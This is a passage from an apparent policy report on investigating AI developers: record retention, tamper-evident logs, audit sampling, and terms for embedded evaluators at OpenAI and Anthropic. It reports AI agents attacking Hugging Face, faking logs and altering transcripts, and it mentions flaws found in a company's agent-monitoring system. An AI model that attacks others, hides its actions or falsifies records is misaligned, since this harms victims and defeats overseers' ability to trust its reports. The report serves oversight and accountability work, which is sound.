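| March 11, staff messages | A tester asks for a week's delay; the release manager replies that the medical test isn't a required one | A person with influence over the release knew, and had a reason for going ahead |
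| March 12, safety case | The update passes every required test; the medical test does not appear | What the decision-makers read |
| March 13, approval minutes | Four executives approve the release if staff check health complaints every day | Who decided, and on what condition |
| March 23, complaint log | 31 complaints about medication in a week, against a usual 6; no sign of a daily check | The company had a warning and did not meet its own condition |

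If asked for an explanation, the company might write that the update passed all required tests, that senior leaders approved it with extra monitoring, and that engineers restored the old version within a day of confirming the problem. All of that could be true, but the explanation would leave out the test that found the fault, the tester's warning, the complaints that arrived before engineers confirmed the problem, and the fact that the extra monitoring never happened.

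The full set of records also points to different remedies. Restoring the old version would fix this fault, but the next update could fail the same way unless the medical test were required and a named person had to read the complaints.

Investigators should still be careful about blaming the manager. Perhaps the manager knew that an unreliable AI grader had scored the medical test. They would need the 400 questions and the replies to check the scoring. The test's date also matters, because if it had taken place on March 14, after the approval, the executives could not have seen the results beforehand and the tester's warning would have been based on a hunch.

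### How long companies must keep records

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They keep incident information for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. They must also track the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they need not compile them until the AI Office asks. A compilation written during an investigation will tend to favor the company, so officials should also ask for the original dated records.

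The state laws require much less. Glassman notes in *California's SB 53* that developers must explain redactions in their published reports and keep the redacted text for at least five years. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) sets the same retention period from January 2027. These rules preserve the full text of a published report, which may only summarize the tests behind it.

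An earlier bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes a duty to record and keep test results in the act that the governor signed in December 2025. A March 2026 amendment replaced the article of the act that contained this duty, and the new transparency section does not include it. In the invented case, the older rule would have required the developer to keep the March 9 spreadsheet if the test was part of an assessment the law covered.

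Neither the Code nor these state provisions set a clear retention period for ordinary conversation logs or staff messages. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but general chatbots do not normally fall into that category. According to the Code's introduction, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of it. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company's routine deletion had removed key data before the investigation began. They suggest keeping flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days.

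Keeping every health conversation for years would create a serious privacy risk, so keeping flagged conversations longer is a sensible compromise. But 90 days seems short, because a neurologist might need that long to link two relapses to a chatbot, and the company's software may never have flagged the conversations that caused them.

### Preservation orders and tamper-evident logs

A preservation order requires a company to stop deleting material that an investigator may need. In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X, the social media platform, to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year (Reuters, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, 2026). Users had been sharing images of undressed women and children on the platform. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to GDN Online's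 longer version of the Reuters report. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into the chatbot (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*).

The European Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to order X to retain internal records on its chatbot Grok (CADE, *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*). The Commission's 2026 regulation on AI Act investigations contains no express power to do this. It does allow urgent interim measures, which might include preserving evidence, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A regulator often needs to preserve evidence before it can show either. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a short provision that lets the Commission order preservation on reasonable suspicion alone.

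An order to preserve evidence about an AI system should name the model versions, instructions and filters to be kept, as well as the documents. It should require the company to keep the old version in working order and suspend automatic deletion of staff chats, and it should last as long as the case might. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a long-running breach, the five years begin only when the breach ends. A signatory could therefore delete an early incident file in line with the Code while the Commission could still fine the company.

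Preserved records are useful only if nobody has altered them. Investigators can check this with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1})

Here r_n is the new entry, h_{n−1} is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that calculates fingerprints. Anyone who edits the tester's message of March 11 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The company could recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but a rewritten log would no longer match it.

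This method proves only that an entry has not changed since the company sent the fingerprint. The entry may have been false from the start, as with the logs that AI agents faked in the Hugging Face breach, or the system may never have recorded the event. Hashing also works better for finished files, such as model weights, than for databases that change every hour. Investigators need dated copies of those databases.

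### Interviews and missing documents

Interviews work best after investigators have read the documents. They can then show the release manager the March 11 message and ask what "required" meant, who wrote the list of required tests, and whether anyone told the executives. It helps to interview the tester without the manager or the company's lawyer in the room, though staff should be free to bring their own lawyer.

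The AI Office can interview people at companies that build products on their own models, but the 2026 regulation gives it no separate power to interview people when it evaluates the models themselves. People may also fear the consequences of speaking. The Code broadly describes retaliation against those who inform authorities about systemic risks, including bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace, but it lists the absence of retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than a direct promise. In California, late changes to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An outside tester who reported a chatbot's risks would therefore have less protection than some employees.

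To detect selective disclosure, investigators need a list of the records that should exist, drawn from a source the company did not prepare for them. The system that schedules computing jobs is a good source. If it shows 14 test runs in the week before release and the company hands over 11 results, investigators can ask for the other three. They can also request everything from randomly chosen dates, or get the same conversation from both participants.

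Legal penalties help if they cover omissions. When a company responds to the Commission's preliminary findings, the information it submits must be "correct, complete and not misleading", and it must sign the documents electronically. The Commission can require a description of each passage that the company redacts as confidential, and can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading information.

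California and New York prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. New York's earlier bill also expressly prohibited knowingly making materially misleading omissions from the documents it required. Probably none of these rules would cover the company's summary of the epilepsy update, since bad medical advice falls outside their definition of catastrophic risk.

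### Searching large archives

Companies can also hide a document by handing over too many others with it. The Commission limits a company's written reply to 50 pages but sets no fixed page limit on evidence in the annexes. An archive of staff messages could easily contain millions of items, more than a team of 40 can read.

AI tools can search such an archive in hours, but they miss coded or indirect language, misread jokes and sometimes invent quotations. Gomez and colleagues note that automated audit tools need oversight themselves, which could lead to an endless series of checks. In practice, people can end the series by reading samples themselves.

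Suppose an AI tool searches 2 million messages and flags 4,000 as relevant to the release. Reviewers read a random 400 of these and find 300 relevant, so about 3,000 of the flagged messages are probably relevant. They then read a random 3,000 of the messages the tool rejected and find none relevant. By the 3/n rule, about 2,000 of the rejected messages (1 in 1,000) could still be relevant, in which case the tool found only 60% of the relevant messages.

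Reading more random messages would reduce the uncertainty slowly. It would be better for people to read everything that the tester, the manager and the four executives wrote in the two weeks before the release, and to sample the rest. They should also check whether the tool finds documents they already know are important, and read the original of any message before relying on it. If the tool runs on a model made by the company under investigation, a second search with a different model is a sensible precaution.

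### Relying on a company's internal auditors

Many of these checks would be easier for someone already inside the company. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who examine how an organization manages its risks and report to its board. The Code asks companies to make someone, supported by internal audit or an equivalent, responsible for telling the board whether risk management is adequate. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal auditors can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company's security systems. They also know how teams really work and can follow a problem for years. An internal auditor might have noticed in ordinary times that staff were leaving medical tests out of safety cases.

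The objection is that the company is auditing itself. It pays the auditors, and those with enough technical knowledge may have helped to build the controls they are checking. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for such people, and favor a small internal team that brings in outside specialists. Audits can also be too slow. They put the interval between major releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three in a row. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks.

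Internal audit is most useful to a regulator as a source of leads. Auditors' working papers show which records exist and where the weak points are, and a serious finding against the company is unusually credible because the auditors had little to gain from it. A favorable finding deserves less trust, so the regulator should ask what the auditors could not see, which of their recommendations management rejected, and whether anyone edited the report before it reached the board. It should then repeat a random sample of the checks itself.

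## Placing evaluators inside companies and keeping them independent

Internal auditors can see almost everything in a company, but the company employs them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer's premises or systems, and the hope is that they will have an internal auditor's access without the same loyalty to the company. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. The first arrangements have produced findings that remote testing probably would have missed, but the companies being evaluated have so far set most of the terms.

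### What presence adds, and what it risks

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which testers cannot see by querying the model.

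In the epilepsy chatbot case, a remote tester could establish that the new version endorses dangerous plans. An evaluator working inside the company might also hear about the colleague who asked for a week's delay, and ask to see the test results that afternoon. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

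A trial at OpenAI in July and August 2026 supports this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

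Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on it for data, office space and permission to return, and after a few months they may start to see its habits as normal. They could take the company's secrets to a rival. The company can also cite their presence as proof of openness even if they saw very little, which could leave the public worse informed than if no evaluators had gone in.

### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

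Two American industries have had resident inspectors for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones.

| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Examiners at large national banks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Immediate access to the plant, equal to a regular employee's; staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived | Access to all of the bank's affairs; can question officers under oath |
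| Who pays them | The NRC, mostly from fees that license holders must pay | The OCC, from fees that banks must pay |
| Rotation | Normally no more than seven years at one plant | About five years for the lead examiner |
| Later jobs | General federal ethics rules | One-year ban on senior examiners taking paid work with the bank |
| Publication | Most inspection reports are public | Ratings and findings are mostly confidential |

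In both cases the industry ultimately pays for the inspection, but a plant or bank cannot choose its inspector, withhold the fee or dismiss the inspector.

Even these powers do not guarantee that inspectors will notice a fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the NRC's resident inspectors had missed it. NRC officials who worked far from the plant had also let it run past the date set for an inspection. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they did this largely to spare the plant's owner the cost of an early shutdown.

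The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one of the bank's trading units lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the unit out of its reports and that the OCC had tolerated the gaps. A 2009 internal review of the New York Federal Reserve, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found supervisors who deferred to banks and feared speaking up.

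Failures like these attract attention, so they are a poor guide to what presence does on average. More useful evidence comes from *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), which studied a regional supervisor of savings institutions that moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. The supervisor lost much of its staff in the move, so it carried out far fewer examinations. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

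*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) tested for leniency more directly. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

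These studies measure how often examiners visit and whom they answer to, but neither isolates the effect of basing examiners on site. They suggest that less contact makes supervision worse, and that examiners are lenient more because they worry about the consequences of a tough finding than because they become friends with the staff. Rotating examiners addresses only the friendships. An AI evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill to regain access has a much stronger reason to worry about the consequences than a bank examiner does.

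### METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face breach

The most informative case so far began on July 29, 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, rather than the two days they had planned.

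OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was each one for?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others closely resembled a list that METR had published the day before the agreement. The investigators could not look into whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A regulator trying to correct the fault would need answers to all of these. The dates also mattered because similar behavior had appeared in training as early as May, and the agents were still compromising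 OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model under different instructions to find out why it had acted as it did. They could read what the model had done and request data from OpenAI, but they could not search the company's systems directly. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

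For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could show what the attack looked like but not what share of the agents took part, because it left out most of the agents that didn't. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the same communication channel. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in all.

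To check whether their set was missing any agents, the investigators took 100 random messages from the channel and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if they had traced all 100, up to about 3% could have been missing, by the 3/n rule. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would not have had this assurance.

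Three people could not read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators admitted that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. The agents under investigation had also altered some of the transcripts, making them unreliable.

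OpenAI did not pay the investigators, and it agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. It allowed them to quote the models' raw reasoning only 30 times, although their private report had more than 100 such passages. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

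In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by their conclusions. They took no fee and OpenAI did not need to threaten them, but the prospect of losing access in future investigations was enough to influence the wording. Readers know this only because the investigators disclosed it.

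According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the report, and the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders, including the next investigators.

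### How METR's terms changed from one job to the next

METR did several other assessments in 2026 under widely varying conditions. Its pilot Frontier Risk Report, published in May, drew on a questionnaire about companies' practices. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its questionnaire answers and gave METR remote access to the model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the evaluation.

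The trial of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August gave METR and Redwood much deeper access but weaker rights to discuss it. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The Hugging Face investigation overlapped with this trial by two weeks and involved the same company and nonprofits, but its terms let the investigators say where redactions had occurred. The terms differed because the parties negotiated them, and no rule required either arrangement.

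In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

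METR could publish a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to dislike, but the redactions meant readers could not check it. A company has little reason to hide evidence that would weaken an unwelcome finding, so redactions are more worrying in a report that clears the company, where the missing pages might contain evidence of a problem.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and tokens. The page describes METR's assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The assessments it lists as having no company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator of a closed model has to maintain a working relationship with the developer, regardless of who funds the evaluator.

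### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

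Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while for new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text, only the redaction of confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

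The companies worry that an evaluator who has seen one lab's methods will take them to another. They have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Having employees watch would make it nearly impossible for an evaluator to talk frankly with a nervous engineer. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once is easier to defend, but it would tie up scarce experts and stop them from comparing companies, which is one of the more useful things an outsider can do.

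Researchers had set out their own terms on September 18 in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 people have since signed, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks for:

- evaluators that keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no reward that depends on their findings;
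- several evaluation organizations with different expertise, free to report where they disagree;
- publication of findings, methods and terms, with a time limit on redaction and a short list of permitted grounds, such as intellectual property, privacy and security;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
- the access that the company's own highly privileged staff would have for the same work, including private conversations with employees.

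Both sides accept that a company may redact real trade secrets. They disagree about who decides what counts as one, which is often hard to tell. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of how the main model in the Hugging Face breach was trained. A rival might well profit from those details, and a regulator would need them to work out what caused the fault.

Giving a regulator the unredacted report would resolve much of this, because the company could keep its secrets from competitors while sharing them with officials who can order a correction. The evaluator should still be free to tell the public that something important is missing. A company's right to approve reports, like the one Anthropic reserves over those from new firms, is much harder to justify, because the company could refuse approval and its newest evaluators have the least standing to object.

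Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Accenture and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, so Faculty would have difficulty meeting the letter's condition about other business, however honest its staff are.

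### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations.

Apollo Research is placing six researchers at OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and results, and can query versions of models saved during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

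Apollo also cannot publish anything based on a conversation with those employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In the epilepsy case, an evaluator who heard about the tester's warning over lunch could not report it unless OpenAI confirmed it or the evaluator found the message.

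Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. But it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

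METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. This looks like contract work to thezvi. It may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

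None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and Von Arx said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms.

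Apollo and OpenAI were disputing access within three weeks of their arrangement. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not granting the promised access and was treating one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the audit. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accused him of misrepresenting the initial access and trying to influence ongoing talks. Chen said that the assessors had access to the company's largest run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

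Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. But they know about the disagreement, partly because a clause lets Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. A similar disagreement might have stayed private under the terms of the summer trial.

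### Six tests of independence

If the developer of the epilepsy chatbot invited an evaluator in, it could weaken the evaluation without anyone lying. It could choose a firm with no medical expertise, or one that hopes for a larger contract. It could limit the work to cybersecurity, or leave the worried tester off the list of approved interviews. It could redact the March 9 test as confidential, or end the project once the questions became awkward. Asking who selects the evaluators, who pays them, who sets the scope, who approves interviews, who edits the report and who can end the work therefore helps in judging an arrangement.

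| | Nuclear and bank inspectors | METR and Redwood on the breach | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The regulator | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | The regulator, from compulsory fees | Nobody; OpenAI gave free computing credits | OpenAI hired it, according to Infobae | Nobody; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
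| Who sets the scope? | The regulator, within the law | Both sides; OpenAI chose the dates | Both sides, who now disagree about it | Both sides; OpenAI rules on further requests |
| Who approves interviews? | The inspector decides | Investigators asked; OpenAI staff took part voluntarily | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who edits? | The regulator | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions and comments | Apollo, subject to redactions and rules on quoting staff | Transluce, subject to redactions and silence on internal models |
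| Who can end it? | The regulator | No law obliged OpenAI to continue | No law obliges OpenAI to continue | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |

Who pays the evaluator may be the least informative test of independence here, though it's usually the first one people think of. Nuclear plants fund the inspectors who can shut them down, while METR took no fee and still softened its wording with future access in mind. The arrangements in the first column differ from the rest because the company can't refuse the next visit.

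The scope of an evaluation matters nearly as much, because it can decide the result before work begins. An evaluator with full editorial control but a narrow question may publish a true and reassuring answer that readers take to cover much more. Readers should first check what the evaluator agreed not to examine.

The arrangements in the last three columns are still worth having because they have produced, or may produce, evidence that no regulator has obtained through legal compulsion. But a regulator should treat the findings with the same caution as those of a company's internal auditors.

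### Assurance levels and evaluators required by law

Grading audits can stop a modest review from passing for a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the American institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly the best of current practice. At Level 2, auditors examine the company more broadly and rely less on what it tells them. Levels 3 and 4 progressively add continuous checking, and Level 4 conclusions should hold even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors.

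By that standard, the Hugging Face investigation looks like a deep Level 1 audit. It covered one incident. The investigators checked for missing transcripts themselves but relied on OpenAI's word that the ones they received were unredacted. No one yet knows how to do a Level 4 audit of a frontier developer. Readers of a report labeled "Level 1" would at least know that the auditors had not ruled out deception.

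Illinois has gone further than other states in making audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will not be able to refuse an audit, but because they commission it themselves, they can still replace a strict auditor with a milder one the following year.

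An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence could matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it does not show which of them caused the improvement. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI company's safety practices.

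Amodei proposed compulsory evaluators in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic has already taken some steps in this direction on its own. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern.

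Sacks has a point if developers pick the evaluators and help write the standards, since a large company can afford to host evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. The objection is weaker if the duty applies only to the few largest developers and a regulator assigns the evaluators. A legal duty would also remove the incentive that METR described in its footnote, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by inviting no evaluators next time. The wait would give evaluators time to work, though not always enough. A wait of 60 days would cover Transluce's six weeks, but even 90 days would not cover Apollo's four months.

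If a regulator assigns the evaluators, they depend on the government instead of the company, and the government has its own interests. The American testing center stopped publishing its research in 2026, and an administration that wants its companies to win could assign undemanding evaluators or withhold their reports. A law could limit this by requiring a random draw from a list of qualified organizations, fixing the fee in advance, and letting evaluators publish after a set period unless the company persuades a judge that a particular passage must stay secret. But so few organizations are qualified that the draw would often be among three or four, some of which would have worked for the company before.

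## Protecting secrets without shutting out the public's representatives

A judge deciding whether a passage in an evaluator's report must stay secret needs to know what harm its release could do. Developers have four good reasons for secrecy: preventing theft of a model's weights, withholding dangerous details, protecting trade secrets and protecting users' privacy. Each calls for a different safeguard. Some secrecy claims, however, only spare the company embarrassment.

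### Four reasons for secrecy

A stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, and the developer can't get it back. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). The safeguard is to keep the weights on machines that nobody can copy them from, and to give examiners logins that expire automatically. This limits an investigation little, since even white-box analysis doesn't require examiners to have their own copy.

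Dangerous details include wording that gets a model to help build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that in biosecurity even the test questions and answers may be unsafe to publish. A regulator can restrict such details to a few vetted people, often only until the developer fixes the weakness, and still tell the public that the weakness exists.

Trade secrets, such as a model's architecture or training methods, are mainly valuable to rivals, so confidentiality agreements and limits on where people with access can work afterwards give reasonable protection. These secrets also lose value over time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year-old method needs about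 eight times as much computing power as the newest one for the same performance, so a claim of trade secrecy should normally have an end date.

Privacy protects users, so a company shouldn't be able to cite it to withhold totals. Removing names from conversations helps, but a rare illness and the name of a small town can still identify someone. Investigators can read a sample of conversations in a secured room and take away only counts and summaries.

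Embarrassment is harder to spot because companies rarely give it as a reason for withholding information. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or keep version details vague so that it can show examiners a different model from the one it sells. Gomez and colleagues find that sharing documents about how a company governs itself poses little security risk and only a modest risk to its reputation, so the case for giving auditors unrestricted access is clearest for these documents.

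A useful test for whether to withhold a passage is to ask who could misuse it, and how. For the message in which a tester asked to delay the epilepsy chatbot's update, the answer might be that a victim's family could use it in court, which is not a reason to keep it from a regulator.

Article 9 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 allows a similar test. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. The company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give at least another week's notice before disclosing anything.

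### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defense think tank RUSI, rated how much each kind of access contributes to different security risks. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of their matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating.

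| Access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Getting around safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
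| Hosting infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Depth of access is only a rough guide to risk. Someone who can only send queries may learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, and could copy some of its abilities by training another model on its replies. Permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, but few investigations of a fault require changing the developer's live system.

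The matrix draws on the views of 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues describe its ratings as indicative. They wrote the matrix for private evaluators and independent researchers working on closed models, and excluded regulators and law enforcement.

That exclusion matters because many of the recommended safeguards are contract terms, such as a duty to destroy data, whereas a regulator's duties of secrecy come from law. A regulator may also hold several rivals' secrets at once, which makes it a more attractive target for spies. The matrix has no row for users' conversations or staff messages, which investigators of the epilepsy chatbot would need most. The matrix works well as a checklist of possible leaks, but a developer can't fairly cite it as a limit on what a regulator may see.

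### Rooms, company tools and government computers

The simplest secure arrangement is a supervised room where the computers have no outside connection and someone checks whatever leaves. It suits source code, staff messages and other material that a few people can read. If the room is in the company's building, though, the company can probably see which files the examiners open.

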